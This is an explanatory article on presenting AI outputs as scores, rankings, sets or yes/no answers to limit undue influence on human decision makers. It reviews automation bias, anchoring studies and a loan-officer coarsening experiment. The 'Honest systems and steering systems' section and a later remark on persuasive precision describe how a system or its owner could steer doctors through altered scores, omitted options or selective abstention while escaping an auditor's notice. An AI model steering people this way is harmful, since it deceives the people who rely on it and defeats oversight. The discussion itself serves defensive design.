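# Limiting the detail of AI outputs to reduce undue influence on human decisions

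## Output formats and the two kinds of undue influence

In AI decision support, a computer supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that a program has marked, a judge sees a risk assessment before a bail hearing, and a content moderator reviews posts that a classifier has flagged. The system's designers choose how to present its results. They can show the same finding as a score (a number assigned to a case or option, such as a probability), a ranking, an unordered group of options, or a yes or no, or they can choose not to show it.

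These forms differ in granularity, the number of different messages a format allows. Coarsening an output means reducing the number of possible messages, such as by giving a yes or no instead of a percentage. Some reasons for coarsening are practical, such as a small display or a hurried reader. The reason that matters for AI safety is the hope that a less detailed output will have less undue influence. An output has undue influence when it sways a person more than its information warrants, or towards ends the person does not share. These are rather different problems, and a format that helps with one may not help with the other.

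### One prediction in several formats

A hypothetical patient has a cough and shortness of breath. A model assigns 83% to pneumonia, 10% to a blood clot in the lung, 4% to heart failure and 3% to lung cancer. In this example, exactly one of the four diagnoses is right and the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 83% of diagnoses scored 83% are correct.

The bit is the usual unit of message size. A choice among m possible messages carries at most log2(m) bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and doubling the number of possible messages raises this limit by one bit.

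| Format | Output for this patient | Possible messages | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four percentages | 83, 10, 4, 3 | 176,851 | 17.4 |
| Percentage for pneumonia only | 83% | 101 | 6.7 |
| Ranking | Pneumonia, clot, heart failure, cancer | 24 | 4.6 |
| Unordered set | Clot, pneumonia | 15 | 3.9 |
| Yes, no or abstain ("Is it pneumonia?") | Yes | 3 | 1.6 |
| Yes or no | Yes | 2 | 1 |

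The first row gives the number of ways four whole percentages can add up to 100. A single percentage can take 101 values, from 0 to 100. Four diagnoses have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Each diagnosis is either in the set or out of it, which makes 16 possible sets, or 15 without the empty one.

A doctor who sees only the percentage for pneumonia doesn't know how the other 17% is divided. That matters if she would order a scan for a 10% risk of a clot but not for a 2% risk. The percentage may also pull her own estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A ranking shows that the clot is second but not how far apart the diagnoses are, since scores of 28, 26, 24 and 22 would produce the same ranking as 83, 10, 4 and 3. The unordered set in the table is a prediction set, which contains the options the system has not ruled out, here every diagnosis with at least 5%. It includes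 the clot but doesn't show that pneumonia is about eight times as likely.

A yes-or-no output needs a threshold, the score at which the answer changes. With a threshold of 50%, patients at 51% and 99% both get a "yes". Abstention, where the system gives no answer on a case, helps a little. If the system abstains between 30% and 70%, the doctor knows that "yes" means more than 70%, but she still learns nothing about the clot.

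The number of bits falls from row to row in the table, but a format with fewer bits cannot always be worked out from one with more. For example, a reader can work out the yes or no from the percentage for pneumonia, but not the full ranking, even though the ranking has fewer bits than the percentage. The number of bits also limits how much information a message can carry, but does not measure how strongly the message influences a decision. A bare "yes" might influence a doctor more than "83%" does, because it leaves out the remaining 17% of doubt.

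### Full lists, short lists and single suggestions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is an early source for the idea that these forms differ in how much control they leave to people. It reviews how people operate remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and sets out ten levels of automation. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) credits Sheridan and Verplank with the first taxonomy of this kind. According to *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), they built it by assigning the functions "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells" to either the human or the computer.

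The current version of the scale dates from 2000, and *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reprints it. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upwards, the scale describes who acts. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human only a limited time to veto, and by level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. For the patient above, the computer would list all four diagnoses at level 2, pneumonia and the clot at level 3, and only pneumonia at level 4.

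A full list of diagnoses that is the same for every patient carries no bits, since there is only one possible message. A short list of exactly two diagnoses out of four has six possible versions, or 2.6 bits. A single suggestion has only four, or 2 bits, but it leaves the doctor with less to choose from than the short list does. A designer can therefore cut the number of possible messages while reducing a person's control.

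Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale's single dimension suggests that more automation always means less human control. He proposes treating automation and control as separate dimensions and aiming for high levels of both. The objection seems right for output formats, because a program can do a great deal of analysis and still present the result in a way that leaves the choice open. The scale is still in use. In *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that helps people explore data through charts, 20 of 36 systems offered a few options instead of the entire set.

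Offering options also has drawbacks. Kaber and Endsley designed ten levels of automation and tested them with thirty students, who had to eliminate targets moving across a screen. The students handled the most targets when they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They handled fewer when they and the computer generated the options jointly, possibly because they were overloaded, according to Kaber and Endsley. A fast control task is quite different from medical diagnosis, so this is at most weak evidence about how options affect diagnosis.

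### Over-trust and neglect

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, against one's own evidence. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish the two errors it produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a doctor treats pneumonia because the screen shows "yes", although the patient's swollen leg points to a clot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, a doctor never considers heart failure because it is missing from the system's set of possible diagnoses.

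Kaber and Endsley describe a fatal case of omission. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit, killing all but one person aboard, because its flaps were in the wrong position for take-off. The crew relied on an automated warning, which had failed, and did not check the flaps themselves. The warning could only sound or stay silent, which is about as coarse as an output can get, and the crew took the silence for an all-clear. Coarse formats evidently do not prevent automation bias by themselves.

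Automation neglect is the opposite fault, giving an automated output less weight than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues study the closely related problem of algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite having evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Their example is the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it.

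To measure both faults, Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them revise their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of a comparable public sample, which suggests that training matters, though the study's design cannot prove it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

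The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, documents automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and describes growing evidence from generative AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Ziadeh and Knoche found a more divided literature on data analysis. Some studies show clear automation bias and others little or none, and researchers disagree on whether domain experts are prone to it, even with systems that make a single suggestion.

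Bengio and colleagues pay particular attention to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants. The researchers showed people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had planted the values themselves, some right and some wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong value as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. This small extra effort led them to flag fewer values and let more of the wrong ones through. People with a favourable attitude to AI also accepted more wrong values and were less accurate.

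Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, so some of what looks like over-trust is probably inability to check. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. In this experiment, however, whether the first three values were all correct or all incorrect made no meaningful difference.

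### Following the advice and deciding well

The suggestions had more influence on participants who had to type in corrections, but these participants were no less accurate overall. They accepted more wrong values than the other group but rejected fewer right ones. They handled 68% of the values correctly, against 66% in the other group, and accuracy did not differ once Beck and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics in a regression.

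Adherence is how often people's final decisions follow the system's output, whether that output is right or wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that accuracy can vary widely at the same level of adherence. Suppose a system is right on 20 of 30 yes-or-no cases, and people follow it on 20. They get all 30 right if they overrule only its 10 errors, but only 10 right if they follow all its errors and overrule 10 of its correct answers. The range narrows as adherence rises, so people who follow the system on 27 cases will get between 17 and 23 right.

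A stricter measure leaves out the cases in which person and system agree anyway, because a doctor who already suspected pneumonia may not have used the output at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly defines the level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H],

the probability that the final decision a matches the AI's recommendation y_AI, given that this differs from the human recommendation y_H.

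Even γ mixes good and bad reasons for switching. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore separates four outcomes. When the person was right at first and the advice is wrong, keeping the decision is correct self-reliance and changing it is over-reliance. When the person was wrong at first and the advice is right, changing the decision is correct AI reliance and keeping it is incorrect self-reliance. If a hospital replaces percentages with a yes or no and γ falls, the doctors may be rejecting more bad advice or more good advice, and the hospital needs the four separate counts to find out which.

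Low influence is not valuable in itself. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 50%, sees a model's calibrated estimate of 83%, and adopts it. The model has strongly influenced her, but if it had access to everything she knew, none of that influence was undue. Turning off the display would remove the influence and leave her with a worse estimate.

There is some disagreement about what to aim for instead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying, however good the results. That is a demanding standard. If a system is right 95% of the time and nobody can tell which answers are wrong, accepting everything may be the best policy available, but it also leaves a person most exposed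 if the system, or whoever controls it, stops being honest.

### Honest systems and steering systems

The errors discussed so far were accidents, or researchers' imitations of accidents. Nobody chose the system's outputs for their effect on the reader. In this first kind of undue influence, the problem comes from how people weigh an honest output. A fairly simple way to test for it is to show people the same predictions in different formats, on a realistic mix of cases, and count their good and bad decisions.

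In the second case, a system or its owner chooses outputs to steer people. Bengio and colleagues also separate the two cases, discussing manipulation and automation bias in different sections. For example, a clinic's owner might want fewer expensive scans for blood clots. If doctors see all four percentages, the owner can have the clot's 10% lowered to 1%. If they see a set of diagnoses, the owner can have the clot left out. If they see a yes or no, the owner can have the threshold for pneumonia lowered. If the system may abstain, it can avoid scans without stating anything false, by giving no answer for the patients whom an honest answer would send for one.

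Average accuracy is a poor test for steering, because a system can give honest answers on 99 patients and then use the trust it has earned to steer the decision on the hundredth. The test must measure the worst result the format permits when messages are chosen with hostile intent. Limiting the number of messages is most directly appealing here, because a system with two possible answers has only two ways to push the reader at any one time. Proposals to make a very capable AI a kind of oracle that can only choose its answers from a short list are based on this idea.

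But coarsening can also remove evidence of the steering. Suppose the owner adds ten points to every pneumonia score. An auditor who compares scores with outcomes will see that something is wrong, because only about 73% of the patients scored at 83% had pneumonia. If doctors and the auditor get only a yes or no with a threshold of 50%, the same change affects the answer only for patients whose original score was between 40% and 50%. This does less damage, but it also leaves the auditor with much less evidence of the change.

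## How a displayed number pulls human estimates

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate closer to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 with a wheel of fortune. They spun it to get a number between 0 and 100, asked participants whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65.

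If AI scores anchor people in the same way, hiding the number seems an obvious remedy, since nobody can anchor on a number they never see. Other remedies have a poor record. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) reviewed the research and found that warnings did not work and that rewards for accuracy reduced anchoring very little, if at all. Most people who showed the effect denied that the number had influenced them. The effect is unusually well established. *The Robustness of Anchoring Effects on Preferential Judgments* replicated the classic experiments in 36 samples and found stronger effects than the original.

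### Measuring the pull

The anchoring index is the change in the estimate divided by the change in the anchor:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. To choose comparable anchors for different questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had a separate group answer without an anchor and used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors.

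Anchors also influence professionals. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a demand for either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. The higher demand led to sentences almost 8 months longer, which also works out to an index of about 0.36. The judges knew that the demand came from a non-expert, a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

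With a wheel of fortune, any index above zero is an error. An AI score is different because it usually carries some information, so people should move towards it to some extent. Researchers often measure this movement by the weight of advice,

w = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 50%, sees a score of 83% and settles on 65%, the weight is 15/33, or about 0.45.

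*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but that general practitioners who received an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. It also cites the view that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. This is only a rule of thumb, since a much more accurate adviser deserves more weight.

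### Why numbers anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed this effect to insufficient adjustment. People start at the number and move away from it only until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 25% when starting from 10%, and at 45% when starting from 65%.

If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of twice or half the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit made no significant difference. These results count against the model, but not decisively, because participants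 with the limit did not report feeling more hurried, even though they finished in about half the time.

Another explanation is selective recall, in which considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. A doctor who sees 83% for pneumonia might think of the patient's cough and forget the swollen leg. Röseler and colleagues write that experiments published in 2019 and 2021 have falsified this account. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), which reports seven studies with 5,279 participants, suggests a newer explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. For example, participants were less likely to move at least 6 units away from the number shown when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15.

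People may also treat the number as information because they assume that whoever mentioned it had a reason. Chapman and Johnson call this a potentially uninteresting cause and prefer experiments that rule it out by using clearly irrelevant anchors, such as participants' own phone numbers. It is probably the most interesting cause for AI scores, because designers intend those scores to be informative.

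These explanations lead to different expectations about coarsening. If people adjust from a starting number, a message without a number gives them nothing to adjust from. If they treat the output as information, they may well give even a bare "yes" too much weight.

### Precise and round numbers

A system could coarsen its output and still show a number. Rounding to the nearest 10%, for example, would turn 83% into 80% and cut the possible messages from 101 to 11. Research on prices suggests that rounding might weaken the anchor.

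*Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people adjusted their estimates less when they started from a precise number than from a round one. Janiszewski and Uy suggest that a precise number makes people think on a finer scale. Someone who starts at $28,000 might adjust in steps of $500 or $1,000, while someone who starts at $27,750 might use steps of $50 or $250 and so stay closer to the starting number after the same number of steps.

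The samples were fairly small. Most of the original studies had between 43 and 85 participants, and a later replication by Chandler had about 120, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018). Chandler again found that precise anchors led to smaller adjustments, but did not find the original interaction, in which precision mattered more when people had reason to adjust further. FORRT's record for *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, part of an atlas of replications, lists the result as a success. Replication Index argues that the interaction was the key finding and calls the success a coding mistake. Coarsening relies on the simple effect of precision, which did replicate but was much weaker. The reported test statistics imply that precision explained about 5% of the remaining variation in the replication, against at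 least 22% in the original.

House sales show a similar pattern. Janiszewski and Uy looked at 12,581 sales in one Florida county and found that sellers who asked for a precise price, such as $499,500 rather than $500,000, got closer to their asking price (Association for Psychological Science, *Pricing and the brain*). In *The Price Precision Effect*, Thomas, Simon and Kadiyali (2010) found that precisely priced houses sold for more in two other markets. The difference was small, about 0.7% in South Florida and less on Long Island (New York Sun, *Study: Precisely Priced Homes Sell for More*). Sellers who choose precise prices may also differ from other sellers in ways that sales records don't show. However, in an experiment by Thomas and colleagues, a nationally representative sample of homeowners was willing to pay more when the price was, for example, $364,578 rather than $365,000.

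*Precise offers are potent anchors* (Mason, Lee and colleagues, 2013) found that people in negotiations made counteroffers closer to precise offers than to round ones, even when the amounts barely differed. When 247 people imagined selling a textbook, they asked for an average of $10.56 more than an offer of $20, but only $7.79 more than an offer of $19.85 or $20.15. Mason and colleagues then had 130 pairs negotiate the price of a car face to face. Sellers asked for about $3,200 more than a precise opening offer and about $4,200 more than a round one, a medium-sized effect (0.57 standard deviations). But the buyers who made precise offers had also opened somewhat higher, and the final prices did not differ significantly ($12,932 after precise offers and $13,022 after round ones). Precision clearly reduced how far people moved from the first number, but there is much less evidence that it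 changed the final price.

Mason and colleagues think precise offers work because the person making them seems better informed. This explanation implies that an offer can be too precise, and Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) found in *The too-much precision effect* that this happens with experts. All 49 earlier studies they knew of had found that more precision meant more anchoring, but almost all the participants had been amateurs. In their first experiment, 230 amateurs and 223 estate agents saw a house with an asking price that varied in precision from a round €980,000 to €978,781.63. Each extra digit raised the maximum that amateurs would pay by about €30,000. Among the agents, the effect peaked at about five digits and then reversed.

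A third experiment ruled out the possibility that the agents just disliked cents. Another 150 agents imagined buying a chemical plant. On average, they would pay up to €19.6 million when the seller asked for €26,000,000, €22.0 million when the seller asked for €25,750,000, but only €19.9 million when the seller asked for €25,748,637. The experts judged sellers who used very precise prices to be less competent. When car sellers justified such a price, for example by citing a small scratch and an inspection by licensed dealers, it again influenced professional salespeople. The contrast between experts and amateurs was only marginally significant in the first two experiments, so the reversal among experts is less certain than the basic effect of precision.

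A doctor might view a score of 83.27% the way the estate agents viewed those cents, or she might ignore the decimals because computers print them all the time. The price experiments don't show which is more likely, because their numbers came from human sellers and buyers. They do suggest that a system's owner could make a false score more persuasive by giving it a believable level of precision and a plausible reason.

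### A tumour percentage from an AI

Rosbach and colleagues studied anchoring on an AI's estimates among 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

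Participants first worked alone, then two weeks later saw the same images with the AI's percentage, the cells it had detected and some explanatory examples. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The AI was a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI's help reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, participants moved from their original side of the 25% threshold to the AI's side, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The study's automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments. The rate would be higher if it covered only the assessments in which the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, the only ones where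 this mistake was possible.

Average estimates can therefore improve even when the switches that matter for a decision do more harm than good. However, no group assessed the images twice without AI. Some switches would probably have happened without AI, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the participant's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so a pathologist who first said 20% and then saw 40% would end up at roughly 29%, on the other side of the threshold. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants seem to have recognised bad advice to some extent, but it still influenced their estimates.

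The weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An accurate AI and a pathologist taking a careful second look would both tend towards the true percentage, so their estimates would be related even if the pathologist never saw the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser share information.

Under the time limit, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 cases in both conditions, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. This seems to conflict with the river experiment, where hurrying made no difference. Perhaps ten seconds is too short to inspect an image properly, which makes relying on the AI more sensible, while a guess about a river requires no inspection. Rosbach and colleagues cite other mixed findings. In one experiment, people who predicted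 students' performance with an AI's help anchored more strongly when short of time. In a study of consumer prices, time pressure made no significant difference.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants were more confident with the AI than without it, and they relied on it most when they felt most confident. This suggests that a person's confidence after seeing a score is a poor safeguard against undue influence.

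### From estimates to decisions

A displayed number can change an estimate without changing what a person does. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, found that irrelevant numbers had large effects on judgements of risk, and that making doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce these effects. But treatment choices did not differ between people who saw high and low numbers. That could happen if most patients are far from the point at which treatment changes. A doctor who would treat anyone above 50% will treat a patient whether the estimate is 65% or 80%. In the pathology study, a decision counted as changed whenever the estimate crossed 25%.

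Experienced staff can also resist a wrong score. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. For some time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had independent evidence, since they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. Most of the errors were small, so the study is weak evidence of how workers would handle a deliberately falsified score.

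### Recording an estimate first

The explanations above suggest when asking people to write down their own estimate before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring. Chapman and Johnson point out that a remedy is unlikely to succeed if it acts after the stage at which anchoring occurs. If a score affects which facts come to mind, writing an estimate first should help, because people base it on facts they recalled before seeing the score. But if people simply give the score too much credit, they can still do so after writing down their own estimate.

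People who make their own estimate before seeing the AI's answer are still influenced by it considerably. The general practitioners who moved 54% of the way to the advice had already made an estimate, since weight of advice can't be calculated without one, and the pathologists had made theirs two weeks earlier. We can't tell from either result how much further people would have moved without a first estimate, because that requires a comparison group who see the AI's answer straight away.

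However, making a first estimate takes time, which may defeat the purpose of a system meant to save it. The estimate can also become an anchor of its own, leading people to neglect good advice as well as bad. But the practice gives a hospital or an auditor the record of both estimates they need to tell good reliance on the AI from bad.

### From round numbers to category labels

Even if precise numbers anchor people more than round ones do, the experiments do not show that a yes or no anchors them least, because none compared a yes or no with a number.

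| Study | What people saw | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Offers from another person | Precision |
| Loschelder and colleagues | Prices or offers from another person | Precision |
| Brewer and colleagues | Irrelevant numbers | Size of the number |
| Rosbach and colleagues | An AI's percentage | Whether the AI's output was present |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | A risk score from 1 to 20 | Whether the score was right |
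| Beck and colleagues | Values labelled as an AI's | Effort needed to correct a value |

None of these studies varied the precision of an AI's output. The studies that varied the precision of a number compared more precise numbers with less precise ones, so they support rounding 83% to 80% more directly than replacing it with "yes".

Whether a label anchors people probably depends on the kind of answer they have to give. Chapman and Johnson report that anchors work best when they are on the same scale as the answer. In one study, Toronto residents considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Their estimates of what the average resident would pay were $14 after the lower figure and $36 after the higher one. But when the question was what percentage of residents would pay $100, the answers were 24% and 29%, and the researchers found no anchoring effect. By this logic, a "yes"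 label should have little effect on a doctor's estimate of a probability, but it might have more effect on her decision whether to treat, which is also a yes or no.

Two further results fit this idea, though neither tests it directly. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, numerical anchors had no effect when participants chose between two answers instead of giving a number. Röseler and colleagues also describe a 2019 study in which people judged the feelings of characters in stories, and anchoring still occurred even though the anchors were not numbers. Replacing a percentage with a yes or no may therefore reduce the AI's influence on a person's beliefs but increase its influence on their actions.

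## Reducing a score to yes or no

Replacing a score with a yes or no can lead to better decisions when people give the score the wrong weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove this in *Calibrated Coarsening* and test the idea on professional loan staff. A yes or no contains less information than the score behind it, so it could never improve the decisions of someone who used scores perfectly, but people don't use them perfectly. "Calibrated" in the title means that the designer picks the threshold carefully, not that the scores match frequencies.

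A loan officer may give a score too much or too little weight. Like anchoring, this mistake matters only when it moves her belief past the point where her decision changes. If a designer merges the scores that cause such mistakes with neighbouring scores that don't, the officer can no longer react to them separately, and the mistakes may disappear.

### The weight of an AI's evidence

In Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, a loan officer has her own reading of an application and receives a message based on an AI's score. A designer, who cannot see her reading, chooses the rule for turning scores into messages and tells her the rule in advance. Both want the same outcome, so the model involves no steering.

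Each score has a likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more common that score is among applicants who repay than among those who don't. If the score and the officer's own reading are independent pieces of evidence, she should multiply her own odds of repayment by L. To describe a biased officer, Dreyfuss and Hoong use a formula associated with the economist David Grether, which raises the AI's evidence to a power α:

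believed odds = own odds × L^α

An α of 1 gives the correct answer. An α above 1 is automation bias, and an α below 1 is automation neglect. For example, an officer with an α of 2 treats a ratio of 3 as if it were 9, while one with an α of 0.5 treats it as about 1.7.

Suppose an officer's own estimate of the odds of repayment is 1 to 4, or 20%, and the score has a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct odds are 3 to 4, or 43%. If she approves loans only above 50%, she should decline this one. But if her α is 1.5, she treats the ratio as 3^1.5, or about 5.2. Her odds become 5.2 to 4, or about 57%, so she approves it.

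She should start approving loans at a ratio of 4, which would make her odds even. With an α of 1.5, she starts at about 2.5, because 2.5^1.5 is roughly 4. She therefore approves loans with ratios between about 2.5 and 4, which she should decline.

Suppose the designer replaces the score with a message that shows only whether the ratio is above or below 4. For this applicant, the message is "below". The officer was already inclined to decline, and "below" is bad news on average, so she declines and the error disappears. When the message is "above", even an unbiased officer would approve, and she gives the evidence more weight than that officer would, so she approves too.

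In a hypothetical group of applicants, the officer, judging without the AI, puts everyone at 20%, and the AI gives each applicant one of three scores.

| Likelihood ratio of the score | Share of applicants | Correct probability | Her belief after seeing the score | Her belief after seeing the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 79% ("above") |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 57% | 11% ("below") |
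| 1/8 | 66% | 3% | 1% | 11% ("below") |

The last column assumes that she averages her biased beliefs over the scores the message could stand for. Without the AI, she would decline everyone and get 80% of decisions right. She gets 82% right with the scores and 84% with the message, which is as good as an unbiased officer with the full scores. The message improves on the scores by only two points because 43% of the loans she wrongly approved would have been repaid anyway. It also makes her estimate of those applicants' chance of repaying less accurate. The correct figure is 43%, and she estimates 57% with the scores and 11% with the message.

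### When the designer knows the person's own view

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that if the designer knows the officer's own odds, the best output has just two messages, and it beats the full score for any α other than 1. If α is 1, the full score is best.

The proof starts with a threshold at the score where the biased officer would switch from declining to approving. With this threshold, the two messages lead to the same decisions as the full score. The designer then moves the threshold slightly towards the correct switching point. The officer still follows the message, so she now decides correctly on the scores between the old and new thresholds. The designer can continue until the threshold reaches the correct point or the officer stops following the message.

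With automation bias, the designer can always set the threshold at the correct point, so a yes or no removes the bias's effect on decisions. With automation neglect, that threshold may not work. For example, an officer whose own odds are 1 to 4 and whose α is 0.5 treats a ratio of 16 as 4, so she won't approve until the ratio reaches 16. A message of "above 4" covers ratios just over 4 as well as very high ones, so it may not convince her. The designer then has to raise the threshold until "above" persuades her. This leaves some errors but still improves on showing the full score.

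The result holds beyond Grether's formula, for any bias in which a higher score never lowers the officer's belief and her belief after a merged message is some weighted average of the beliefs the separate scores would have produced. The requirement that the designer know the officer's own odds is much more demanding. A designer who knows both those odds and the AI's score has enough information to make the decision, so the message is close to an instruction.

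### One threshold for every case

The designer rarely knows what the officer thinks of each applicant, so has to use the same threshold for all of them. The officer then declines the applicants she considers hopeless and approves the ones she considers excellent, regardless of the yes or no she receives, and follows it for everyone in between.

Moving the threshold has two effects. It changes the recommendation for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds. It also changes when she follows the message, because "above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 30%". If the effect on following is small, the best threshold is close to what Dreyfuss and Hoong call the AI-only boundary, the score above which someone with no other information should approve. If a good loan earns b and a bad one loses c, that score is

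t̂ = c / (b + c).

With equal stakes, the boundary is 50%. If a bad loan loses three times as much as a good one earns, it is 75%.

The approximation depends on two conditions, each of which must hold to within a small error ε. Shifting the threshold must barely change when people follow the message, or there must be few cases in which they are close to changing their minds. And at the boundary, the average benefit of approving must be about the same in the cases where people follow the message as in all cases. If the designer's expected payoff also curves down on both sides of a single peak, the best threshold t* satisfies

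|t* − t̂| ≤ Cε,

where C is a constant that depends on the stakes, the spread of scores and the sharpness of the peak.

Dreyfuss and Hoong consider both conditions realistic. Few people would react differently to thresholds of 50% and 52%, and people tend to ignore the message in cases at both extremes, which should leave the average about the same. The second point is less convincing when overrides mostly go in one direction, for example if officers often insist on approving but seldom on declining.

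Even when the conditions hold, they identify only the best single threshold and don't guarantee that the resulting yes or no leads to better decisions than the full score. A threshold that corrects an officer's errors on some applicants can remove information she would have used well on others. Which effect is larger depends on the people and the cases.

### The loan experiment

Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan specialists in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience, in October and November 2024. The specialists judged real applications to the lender Home Credit, whose records show which applicants repaid on time. They saw the loan's size and yearly payment, the applicant's age, income and time in current employment, and three credit scores. Each correct approval or refusal earned a 10-cent bonus, so the AI-only boundary was 50%.

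After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order, for a total of 7,450. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment. In the other three they saw only whether this estimate was above or below 30%, 50% or 70%. The researchers told them the threshold, how the AI performed and what share of applicants repaid.

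| Output | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Yes or no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Yes or no at 30% | 68.8% |
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Yes or no at 70% | 66.6% |

Reducing the score to a yes or no at a threshold of 50% worked best, as Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted in their registered plan. It beat the full score by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6. The full score's lead over no AI was not statistically significant. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did no better than no AI, so the benefit of coarsening the score depended on the threshold in this experiment.

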